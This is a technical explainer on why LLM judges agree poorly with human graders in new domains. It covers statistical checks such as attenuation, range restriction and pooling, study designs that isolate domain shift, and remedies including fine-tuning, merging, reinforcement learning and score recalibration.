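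## How studies tell domain shift from other causes of low correlation

A judge's scores can correlate poorly with human grades in a new domain for reasons unrelated to its training data. The people may have graded inconsistently, the responses may all be about equally good, or the items may be hard for any judge. Researchers can check some of these explanations with a short calculation, but others need an experiment.

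### Unreliable grades

Human scores are partly a matter of chance, since the same person might give an answer a 6 today and a 7 next week. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses. If the random errors in the judge's scores and the human scores are unrelated, then

r_observed = r_true × √(R_judge × R_human)

This weakening of a correlation by noise is called attenuation. Researchers usually correct only for noise in the human scores, because noise in the judge's scores is a real fault of the judge:

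r_corrected = r_observed / √R_human

In the meeting study, the expert's and the crowd's scores correlated at 0.89. If that is the reliability of the human scores, correcting for their noise raises Prometheus's correlation only from about 0.25 to 0.25/√0.89, or about 0.27. Human noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.25 only if the reliability were about 0.10, in which case two sets of human grades would hardly correlate with each other.

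The 0.89 is only a rough estimate of reliability, because it comes from comparing one expert with the average of ten crowdworkers. But even correcting for a reliability of 0.70 would raise the correlation only to 0.30.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two local judges on 300 responses. Its nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in the human grades is unlikely to be the main reason the judges disagreed with them.

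Reliability also sets two ceilings on agreement, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both. The first is the highest correlation an ideal judge could have with the average human score, which is √R, where R is the reliability of that average. The second is the correlation a typical person reaches, which is lower. Researchers measure it by correlating each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores.

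An ideal scorer can correlate much more closely with the average of many human raters than a single rater does. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored how fluently people spoke a second language. The average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979, so an ideal scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.371, which implies a correlation of 0.60 with the average.

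Suppose a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the average of the human raters' scores. The judge would seem better than a person if we compared that figure with the correlation between two individual raters, which is only about 0.37. But a single rater's correlation with the same average is 0.60, so the judge is worse. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns about this mismatch and corrects for it by holding out each rater in turn, so that people and the judge are measured against comparable targets.

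The same paper warns against sorting items by how well people agreed on them and then using the same ratings to measure human agreement. Some items will be in the high-agreement group by luck, and new raters would agree on them less. The solution is to use one group's ratings to sort the items and another group's to measure human agreement.

Attenuation can also be mistaken for a property of the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judges agreed better with people on qualities where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. It concludes that people and models find the same qualities difficult. But a judge that assessed every quality equally well would show the same pattern, because its correlation with human scores would fall wherever those scores were noisier.

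### A narrow range of quality

A university that checks its entrance exam against later grades has grades only for the students it admitted. The weakest candidates are missing, so the exam seems to predict success less well than it does. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction for this, known as Thorndike's formula:

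ρ = (S/s) r / √[1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)]

For a judge, S is the standard deviation of human scores over the full range of quality, s is the standard deviation in the narrower sample, r is the correlation in that sample and ρ is the correlation over the full range. To predict what a narrower sample does to a known correlation, let u = s/S and turn the formula around:

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

With a true correlation of 0.80 and half the spread, r = 0.40/√0.52, or about 0.55.

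The formula assumes that the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores and that its errors are equally large at every level of quality. Pfaffel and colleagues note that the corrected value is usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one even when these assumptions fail.

Human scores are often bunched together. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that on SummEval, the set of news summaries, 89% of human scores for factual consistency and 88% for fluency were the top mark of 5. When scores vary this little, a low correlation may be a poor guide to how often a judge is badly wrong.

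Ravideshik and Kejriwal compared their three judges with human scores for about 100 pairs of database records. The rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92 across all the pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 across the matching pairs. People had given all the matching pairs high scores, which left almost no differences to rank.

A narrow range of human scores cannot explain the meeting result. It would lower the correlation from 0.80 to 0.25 only if the standard deviation of the human scores shrank to about a fifth of its full-range value. The expert's scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the full-range value would have to be about 16, which is impossible on a 10-point scale.

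### Pooling several groups

A single correlation over several datasets, prompts or models mixes two kinds of agreement: on which groups score higher on average, and on which responses are better within a group. If B is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups and W the share within them, for the judge (J) and for people (H), then

r = √(B_J B_H) × r_between + √(W_J W_H) × r_within

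In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. These figures imply that 0.41 of the 0.47 correlation comes from differences between prompts and 0.06 from differences between responses to the same prompt.

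Replacing the judge's scores for the four responses to each prompt with their average would have left its overall correlation no worse, at about 0.48, but the scores would have been useless for choosing among those responses. Even with the judge's actual scores, choosing the highest-scored response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, and these ties were part of the problem. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked it to compare the two responses directly, and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. A low correlation within prompts can therefore partly reflect coarse scoring rather than an inability to tell the responses apart.

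Pooling datasets can also hide agreement. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, and both the judge's scores and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset.

| Correlation within each dataset | Judge's average in B, compared with A | People's average in B, compared with A | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 higher | 2 higher | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 2 lower | The same | 0.57 |
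| 0.8 | 2 lower | 2 higher | −0.10 |

A poor judge and a good one look almost identical in the first two rows. Researchers usually correct for this by calculating a correlation within each group and averaging the results. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes this method for summaries, which are grouped by source text.

In the meeting study, pooling three assistants of very different quality probably raised Prometheus's correlation. Pooling eight meetings could have lowered it if Prometheus gave lower scores for the same quality in some meetings than in others. Calculating the correlation separately for each meeting would show whether this happened.

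### Harder items

A judge may also do worse on a new test because the test is harder. Qian and colleagues compared judges on RewardBench and JudgeBench, which has 620 deliberately difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They cite Skywork-Critic-70B, which did well on RewardBench and poorly on JudgeBench, as a judge that struggles to generalise, but general models also did much worse on JudgeBench than on RewardBench.

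| Model | Type | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Fine-tuned judge | 90.45% | 65.81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General model | 84.46% | 63.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General model | 89.87% | 67.08% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Reward model | 88.44% | 55.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model | 78.81% | 57.66% |

Skywork-Critic's accuracy fell by 24.6 points and Llama's by 21.4, so most of the fall probably has little to do with judge training. Skywork-Critic's lead over Llama shrank from 6.0 to 2.8 points, which could be due to domain shift or chance. With only 620 pairs in JudgeBench, the change in the lead has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the two models' errors are independent.

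A harder test also narrows the gaps between judges' accuracies, because guessing already scores 50%. Skywork-Critic's score above chance was 17% higher than Llama's on RewardBench (40.45 points compared with 34.46) and 21% higher on JudgeBench, so by this measure it lost none of its advantage. The result also depends on the comparison model. Skywork-Critic was 0.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on RewardBench but 1.3 points behind it on JudgeBench.

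Skywork-Critic may still suffer from domain shift, but its fall from 90% to 66% is poor evidence of it. The results for ArmoRM-8B are stronger evidence. It scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench but 1.9 points lower on JudgeBench, a swing of about four standard errors. However, comparing the two models' falls assumes that difficulty affects both equally. ArmoRM gives a score without writing out any reasoning, so hard maths problems may lower its accuracy more than that of a model that can work through them.

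Matching the items in the two domains on how much human graders disagree about them may not avoid the problem. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found that people and judges have trouble with different items. They fitted one statistical model to SummEval ratings from eight people and another to ratings from 17 prompted models. Each statistical model predicted ratings from the summary's overall quality, the rater's severity, the aspect being rated and the steps of the scale. An item counted as hard if its actual ratings stayed far from the predictions.

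The models' and people's estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. Factual consistency was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the models in 35% and for people in 57%. Some of the weak correlation in hardness is probably attenuation, since a few ratings per item measure hardness imprecisely. Attenuation is a weaker explanation for why the models had more trouble with consistency and people with coherence, because each percentage covers 1,600 summaries.

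### Designs that isolate domain shift

The weakest design only adds a second test set. Dai and colleagues cite work by Ramprasad and colleagues in which automatic measures of factual accuracy correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news summaries and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical ones. A narrower range of quality is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the spread of scores would have to shrink to roughly a tenth of its original size. But noisier grades, harder texts and a different mix of errors could each have contributed, and a second test set changes all of these at once.

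A better check is to run both tests on a baseline that was not trained on human grades. The baseline can be the model the judge was fine-tuned from, or another method, such as the word-matching metrics in the biomedical translation study. If the new test is harder for every method, the baseline's correlation with human graders should fall too.

Kim and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar instructions had caused Prometheus-13B's lower correlations on outside benchmarks. But their results show that its base model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, also did worse on them, so something other than domain shift may have contributed.

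| Test | Llama-2-Chat-13B | Prometheus-13B | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics, made like the training data | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| MT Bench | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| FLASK | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Prometheus's correlation was 0.39 lower on average across the three benchmarks than on the in-domain test, and its base model's was 0.31 lower. So much of the drop would probably have occurred even if the judge's training data had matched the benchmarks. Training raised correlation less on Vicuna Bench and FLASK than on the in-domain test, as expected under domain shift, but raised it more on MT Bench.

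The comparison is rough, partly because Llama-2-Chat often failed to state a readable score. The labels also changed. The first were the scores GPT-4's responses were written to earn, and the later ones were the scores GPT-4 gave when grading. All these numbers measure agreement with GPT-4, so they cannot show how far agreement with people fell.

In a stronger design, researchers train one judge only on other domains and another on the target domain, then test both on the same target items. The items, human grades and spread of quality are identical for both judges, so attenuation, range restriction and difficulty cannot explain a difference in their agreement with human graders. The experiment with weak and strong models' maths answers used this design, with the source of the answers as the domain.

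The most tightly controlled design changes one feature of the same items and keeps everything else, including the human grades. The experiment that filled in the empty reasoning fields of agent logs did this, and replacing placeholders with invented names would do the same for the meeting answers. The change must not alter the correct grade or make the text odd in some new way. Editing the items can show which unfamiliar feature is responsible, but it tests only the chosen feature, whereas holding out a domain measures the combined effect of everything unfamiliar.

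### Three counselling corpora

In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) held out whole domains and estimated a human ceiling. The three corpora contain recordings of students practising a conversation with an actor or a fellow student. Medical students talk to a patient about a tick bite in one corpus and to a parent unsure about vaccinating a baby in another. In the third, future teachers talk to a parent about school. An expert rated each session on a five-level scale.

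Small open models, which were not fine-tuned, scored the transcripts for qualities such as empathy and paraphrasing. Hallmen and André then trained a simple statistical model to predict the expert's rating from these scores and some measurements of voice and facial expression. They trained one version on the other two corpora, and another on four-fifths of the same corpus to predict the remaining fifth. The table gives Spearman correlations with the expert's ratings. The last column is the square root of the reliability of one expert's ratings.

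| Corpus | Sessions | Trained on the other two corpora | Trained on the same corpus | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | 57 | 0.485 | 0.348 | 0.89 |
| Vaccination | 53 | 0.517 | 0.380 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Parent–teacher | 85 | 0.598 | 0.533 | 0.73 |
| Average | | 0.533 | 0.420 | |

Training on data from outside the domain gave better results, the opposite of what domain shift would cause. The outside data had about 1.6 to 3.3 times as many training sessions as the in-domain data, depending on the corpus, but when Hallmen and André cut it to the same size, the average was still 0.506.

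Pooling probably explains some of the rest. The same-corpus correlation combines predictions from five models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data, and small differences between the models' average predictions can lower that correlation. When Hallmen and André compared the two versions within each test fifth, the advantage of outside training fell from 0.113 to 0.065. With only the language models' scores as input, the advantage fell to 0.006. The safest conclusion is that training on other kinds of counselling did no harm.

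This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to fine-tuned judges. The trained part of the system received only 54 numbers per session, so it could not learn shortcuts from the wording of the transcripts. The three corpora also came from one university, and their rating forms covered similar skills.

On the parent–teacher conversations, the model's correlation of 0.598 is about 82% of the human reference of 0.73. On the two medical corpora, the model reached only about 55% of the human reference, so noisy ratings cannot account for most of the shortfall there. Hallmen and André treat these references as rough because the reliability formula does not strictly apply to Spearman correlations.

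A recording fault in the vaccination corpus could easily have been mistaken for domain shift. The microphones had failed to keep the speakers on separate channels, and software assigned 16% of the speech segments to the wrong person. Correcting the speaker labels raised the correlation from 0.414 to 0.517.

### Looking for domain shift without human grades

Human grades for a new domain are expensive, so Huang and colleagues tried to estimate from a judge's own output whether an item is unfamiliar. Their indicator, SE-Cali, uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For an output of T tokens, average entropy is

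SE = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. They then subtract the entropy of the base model:

SE-Cali = SE(judge) − SE(base model)

The aim is to remove the base model's uncertainty and leave only the certainty that judge training added. However, the published formula has the wrong sign for the way they use it. Entropy is low when a model is certain, so the most certain verdicts should have the lowest SE-Cali, but the results treat the highest values as the most certain. They make sense if the order is reversed:

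confidence = SE(base model) − SE(judge)

Suppose the output is a single token that names the better response. If the judge gives the two options probabilities of 95% and 5%, its entropy is 0.20. If the base model gives them 60% and 40%, its entropy is 0.67, so confidence is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. If the base model also gave them 95% and 5%, confidence would be 0, because training had added no certainty.

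Huang and colleagues split four test sets in half by confidence and measured accuracy on the more certain half. (For Auto-J's test set, the figure is agreement with human labels.)

| Test set | JudgeLM, random half | JudgeLM, plain entropy | JudgeLM, SE-Cali | Auto-J, random half | Auto-J, plain entropy | Auto-J, SE-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.5% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
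| JudgeLM | 80.4% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| PandaLM | 67.5% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| Auto-J | 43.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 46.1% | 53.0% | 52.3% |

Both indicators clearly identify items on which the judge is more often right. But plain entropy does about as well as SE-Cali, so subtracting the base model's entropy adds little. SE-Cali also works on JudgeLM's own test set, where the material is familiar, so it seems to pick out items that are difficult for the judge, whether or not they come from a new domain.

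CascadedEval, which builds on SE-Cali, keeps the judge's verdict on the more certain half of the items and sends the rest to GPT-4. The table shows the results for JudgeLM. The last column averages JudgeLM's and GPT-4's separate results, which is what sending a random half of the items to GPT-4 should give.

| Test set | JudgeLM alone | GPT-4 alone | CascadedEval | Random half to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
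| SALAD-Bench | 82.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| PandaLM | 68.2% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 72.0% |
| Auto-J | 45.3% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| Average | 69.7% | 78.9% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

CascadedEval performs nearly as well as GPT-4 with half as many GPT-4 calls. It beats JudgeLM by 7.8 points on average. Sending a random half of the items to GPT-4 would gain about 4.6 of those points, and choosing the right half adds the other 3.2. The results for Auto-J are almost the same. The comparison is less meaningful on JudgeLM's test set, because GPT-4 supplied the labels.

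The method also defeats much of the purpose of a local judge, since it sends half of the text to an outside company. And it cannot catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently. A judge that has learned to prefer longer answers may be most certain when one answer is much longer, whether or not it is better. Researchers also cannot tell from the judge's confidence that a new group of graders has different standards.

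Agreement between judges is no safer a substitute for human grades. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used panels of prompted judges to predict the outcomes of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Panels with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly (by kappa) as either did with the real outcomes. In one comparison, two panels were each unanimous on the same 36 tests and predicted the same direction every time, although their kappas with the real outcomes were only about 0.2. Fine-tuned judges with the same teacher could similarly share mistakes.

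### What a small human sample can do

A few dozen human grades are enough to detect a large drop in correlation. If a judge's correlation with human graders is 0.25 on 30 independent responses, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.56. That interval is wide, but its upper end is still far below the 0.897 from Prometheus's original test. Detecting smaller drops takes many more grades. A team would need about 150 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a known 0.80 to 0.70.

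A sample graded by one person can show that the judge's agreement with that person is low, but not why. Having a second person grade the same responses would give an estimate of how reliable human grades are, and having the base model grade them would show how well it agreed with people before fine-tuning. Neither step requires a larger sample, although both estimates will be imprecise if there are only 30 responses.

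*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* provides a statistical test of whether a judge could replace one of a team's graders. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted annotator does. The result depends on how good the annotators are. Among the 80 raters of spoken fluency, for example, a judge would need a correlation of only about 0.60 with the average to match a typical rater. Passing in one domain is also no evidence that the judge would pass in another.

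If the goal is an average score for a system, prediction-powered inference can combine a few human grades with many judge scores. In a simple version, people grade a random sample of n responses, and the judge scores that sample and a much larger set of N responses. The estimate is

estimated human average = ȳₙ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ is the average human grade in the sample, f̄ₙ is the judge's average grade on the same sample, f̄_N is its average on the large set, and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. If the judge is always three points too harsh, the error cancels in the subtraction.

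A judge that agrees poorly with people makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When N is very large and λ has its best value, using the judge multiplies the number of human grades needed for a given precision by 1 − r². With GPT-4's correlation of 0.82 on the meeting answers, a team would need about a third as many grades as without a judge. With Prometheus's 0.25, it would need 94% as many. If λ were set to 1 instead, and the judge's scores and the human scores were equally spread out, the team would need 50% more grades with Prometheus than without it.

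Dai and colleagues call combining model and human evaluation promising but controversial, partly because the results depend on the evaluation prompt. Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models, so human grades of one system's answers cannot be used to correct the judge's average for another. Each system being compared needs its own human-graded sample. Even then, the corrected averages do not show which individual grades are wrong.

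## Ways to restore agreement

A remedy has to fit the cause of the disagreement. For example, correcting for harshness won't help a judge that ranks bad answers above good ones. The table lists the main options. Each also requires a separate set of human grades to check whether it worked.

| Remedy | What it can repair | Human labels for the remedy itself |
|---|---|---|
| More training on the new material | Unfamiliar subjects, responses or formats, and new standards if the labels reflect them | A few hundred to a few thousand |
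| Broader training from the start | Unfamiliar material that resembles some of the training tasks | Often millions, but developers can reuse published ones |
| Merging two judges | Weakness in scoring or in comparing | None beyond those used to train the two judges |
| Reinforcement learning | Possibly unfamiliar formats | About as many as supervised training |
| Recalibrating scores | Harshness, bunched scores or a new scale | Around a hundred |
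| A prompted general model | Weaknesses that come from judge training or a poor base model | None |

### A few hundred examples from the new domain

The most direct remedy is to train the judge further on graded examples of the new material. The translation metric COMET improved after further training on 1,000 biomedical judgments, and Qian and colleagues report gains from only 200 to 500 examples.

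Their judge, JudgePanel, is a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out a discussion between several evaluators before its verdict. It learned this from real discussions among larger models. To adapt it, the team ran the larger models on labelled pairs from related datasets, kept 200 to 500 discussions that reached the correct verdict, and trained JudgePanel on those. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

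W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the change and r is the narrow dimension of A and B. With r = 16, adapting a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This limits how much of its general ability the judge can lose. Training took about five minutes per benchmark on eight GPUs.

| Benchmark | Pairs or samples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
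| JudgeBench | 620 | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 16,038 | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The gain on JudgeBench is about 22 pairs. The share of pairs that JudgePanel got right in both orders rose less, from 68.0% to 69.6%. JudgeBench also tests whether judges recognise correct answers, not whether they agree with people. The gain was smallest on PPE, which tests agreement with preferences.

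Qian and colleagues chose the adaptation data to resemble each benchmark, so a company with more unusual material might gain less. They also did not train a version on the same number of unrelated examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the domain.

The number of labels is probably an underestimate too, because it counts only the examples kept after filtering. When the larger models judged 20,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons for JudgePanel's original training, about 8,500 of their verdicts matched the human ones. At that rate, a team would need nearly 1,200 labelled examples to keep 500. Verdicts should match more often on questions with a definite answer.

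Filtering is a more serious problem under concept shift. The pharmacists, for example, fail any answer without a side-effect warning. If the larger models graded as ordinary users do, the filter would remove every example on which the pharmacists and users disagree. The remaining examples would all fit the users' standard, so the judge would learn nothing about warnings. The team could avoid this by describing the pharmacists' rule to the larger models, or by training on the labels alone. Training on labels alone gave lower accuracy in JudgePanel's original training (87.8% compared with 89.5% on RewardBench), but it would keep the examples on which the two groups disagree.

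If the responses are the unfamiliar part, the new examples should come from the newer models, as the experiment with weak and strong models' maths answers suggests.

### Training on many kinds of judging

Developers can also train a judge on many tasks, so that less of the material it later grades is unfamiliar. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge, on 5.3 million human judgments covering 102 tasks. The judgments came from published research, so they paid for no new grading, but standardising each dataset took three to four hours. They tested FLAMe on 11 benchmarks whose tasks were not in its training data, sampling up to 256 examples per task on every benchmark except RewardBench.

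| Benchmark | Base model | FLAMe | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against a source (LLM-AggreFact) | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Choosing the better continuation of a text (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| Scoring summaries (SummFeedback) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 46.5 |
| Comparing literary translations (LitTrans) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
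| Comparing poems (CoPoet) | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Judging paraphrases (Dipper) | 48.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 55.3 | 67.3 | 65.6 |

FLAMe's average gain of 12 points on new benchmarks is impressive, especially because it learned from human judgments rather than GPT-4's. But some of these benchmarks were closer to its training data than others. FLAMe had trained on about a dozen other fact-checking datasets, which probably explains much of its gain on LLM-AggreFact. It had also trained on pairwise comparisons from SummFeedback, so only the scoring format of that benchmark was new. Training made almost no difference on poems and paraphrases. Broad training seems to help most when the new task closely resembles tasks in the training data.

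A judge's accuracy on one new benchmark also does little to predict its accuracy on others. In early experiments, Vu and colleagues found only weak correlations between RewardBench results and results on the other held-out tasks. When they trained FLAMe for another 50 steps on about 400 examples from four of its own training datasets, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, but its ContrSearch accuracy fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. The ContrSearch percentages are consistent with a test set of 113 items, which would make the fall only about 14 answers, but it is still a reason to retest a judge on its old tasks after adapting it to a new one.

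The FARE judges, from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, extend broad training to maths, code and the use of software tools. During training, the model writes four judgments of each example and learns from one that reaches the right verdict. The 20-billion-parameter FARE gained most over its base model on When2Call, which tests whether a judge can identify when a response should call a tool. Its score rose from 61.3% to 76.7%, but its training data included When2Call's own preference pairs. Its average gain on the other four pairwise benchmarks was 3.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter FARE was slightly worse than an ordinary Qwen3-8B on two of them. These benchmarks mostly test correctness, so they provide little evidence of agreement with people.

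Merging separately trained judges, the method used to build Prometheus 2, sometimes works better than training one judge on a mix of tasks. The table, from Kim and colleagues, shows the larger model's agreement with human preferences between two responses.

| Mixtral-8x7B | MT-Bench | Auto-J's test set | HHH Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained as a judge | 71.4% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
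| Trained on comparisons only | 66.3% | 75.7% | 84.2% |
| Trained on both formats together | 68.7% | 74.8% | 82.4% |
| Two copies merged | 72.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Merging was best on all three tests, but on MT-Bench it did little more than recover what training on comparisons had lost. The smaller model's results were less consistent, and on HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, merging scored 5.4 points lower than training on both formats together.

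Averaging two models can produce a better model than either one just because their random errors partly cancel out. To check this, Kim and colleagues merged two copies of the smaller model that they had trained on the same format with different random seeds. This did not help on average, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. The benefit is also limited to those formats. Kim and colleagues point out that Prometheus 2 still cannot handle a 10-point scale or a checklist, which a good general model can follow from a prompt.

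### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

In reinforcement learning, a judge writes several verdicts of its own instead of learning to reproduce given ones, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method compares each verdict with the others for the same example. If verdict i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training raises the probability of verdicts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The judge can use any reasoning that leads to a correct verdict, so it does not have to copy anyone's wording.

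The most striking evidence for this approach comes from judges of images. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model on about 33,600 labelled examples, each a judgment of a single image, such as whether it was safe or matched a description. They then had both judges choose between two images, a format neither had trained on, and scored the choices by macro-F1.

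| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Match to text, one image | Match to text, two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| Supervised | 89.5 | 49.4 | 82.3 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 60.6 |

The supervised judge was the best at judging the safety of a single image, but with two images its score fell to about chance. The reinforcement-trained judge beat the untrained model in both formats. With two images, its lead was about 9 points on safety but only 1.2 points on matching images to text.

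The training method may not fully explain the difference between the judges. Wu and colleagues rewarded the second judge for writing out its reasoning before the verdict, which could help with a new format however a judge is trained. A comparison with a supervised judge that also learned to write out its reasoning would have been fairer.

In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison, but only for scoring single text responses. They trained Mistral-7B on the original Prometheus data, first with TRACT, a supervised method in which the judge writes reasoning and then a score, and then with one of two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table gives Pearson correlations with reference scores from GPT-4 or people.

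| Training | In-domain test | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (TRACT) | 0.939 | 0.507 | 0.562 | 0.521 |
| Then standard reinforcement learning | 0.937 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.529 |
| Then REAL | 0.932 | 0.560 | 0.633 | 0.593 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised the correlations outside the training domain by only about 0.01 on average. Its reward was 1 for the exact score and 0 for anything else, so when the right score was 5, a 4 was no better than a 1. REAL instead calculates an expected score from the probability p(k) that the judge gives each score k, and bases most of the reward on its squared distance from the right score y:

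ŷ = Σₖ k p(k), main part of the reward = −(ŷ − y)²

Suppose y is 5. A judge that gives 5 a probability of 90% and 4 a probability of 10% has an expected score of 4.9, while a judge that gives them 70% and 30% has an expected score of 4.7. Both would probably print a 5, but the first gets a slightly higher reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the out-of-domain correlations by about 0.065 on average, but they remained 0.30 to 0.37 below the in-domain correlation.

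Other reinforcement-trained judges have also done badly on unfamiliar tasks. In the FARE paper's tests, the two sizes of RM-R1 scored 19.9% and 23.9% on When2Call, below the 25% expected from guessing. An ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%, so the test was not too hard for a small model. In Qian and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, JudgeLRM-7B, trained only with reinforcement learning, scored 55.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.7% with prompting. JudgePanel did benefit from reinforcement learning, but only after supervised training on the discussions. Its accuracy on RM-Bench then rose from 83.8% to 87.5%.

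*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) questions the broader claim that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. It argues that the experiments behind the claim used quite different conditions, such as short training runs or data without long written reasoning. It also distinguishes keeping old abilities from gaining new ones, and Wu and colleagues' results involve both. With two images, the supervised judge lost an ability the untrained model had, while the reinforcement-trained judge gained on safety but mostly just kept its ability to match images to text.

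Reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to help with concept shift. If the rewards come from the old graders' labels, the judge will learn those graders' standard.

### Recalibrating the scores

A judge that ranks responses well but gives the wrong scores doesn't need retraining. A team can collect human grades for a sample of responses and learn a function that converts the judge's scores into human ones. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimises

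Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]²

where xᵢ is the judge's score and yᵢ the human score, on the condition that f never falls as the judge's score rises. The function can otherwise have any shape. To find it, the team sorts the responses by the judge's score. Whenever a human score is lower than the one before it, both are replaced by their average, and this continues until no falls remain.

| Judge's score | Human score | Corrected score |
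|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |

The average error falls from 1.6 points to 0.4, though it would be larger on responses that were not used to fit the function.

The judge made one ranking mistake, putting the second response below the third when people preferred the second. The correction turned this mistake into a tie. It could not reverse the order, because f can never give a lower score to the response that the judge scored higher. A strictly increasing function would leave Spearman's and Kendall's correlations unchanged. For the same reason, isotonic regression can't repair a scale that a judge uses backwards unless someone reverses the scores first.

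*MeetBench-XL* tested isotonic regression on 150 meeting-related queries that four people had graded. It fitted the function on one part of the data and evaluated it on another. Pearson correlation with the human scores rose from 0.71 to 0.78, and Spearman correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. The 95% intervals for the Pearson correlation were 0.64 to 0.77 before and 0.72 to 0.83 after. They overlap, but both come from the same responses, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the gain was due to chance.

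The rise in Spearman correlation is surprising. If the benchmark applied a single correction to the overall score, as described, the whole rise must come from merging different scores into ties. That would help if many of the judge's finer distinctions were noise.

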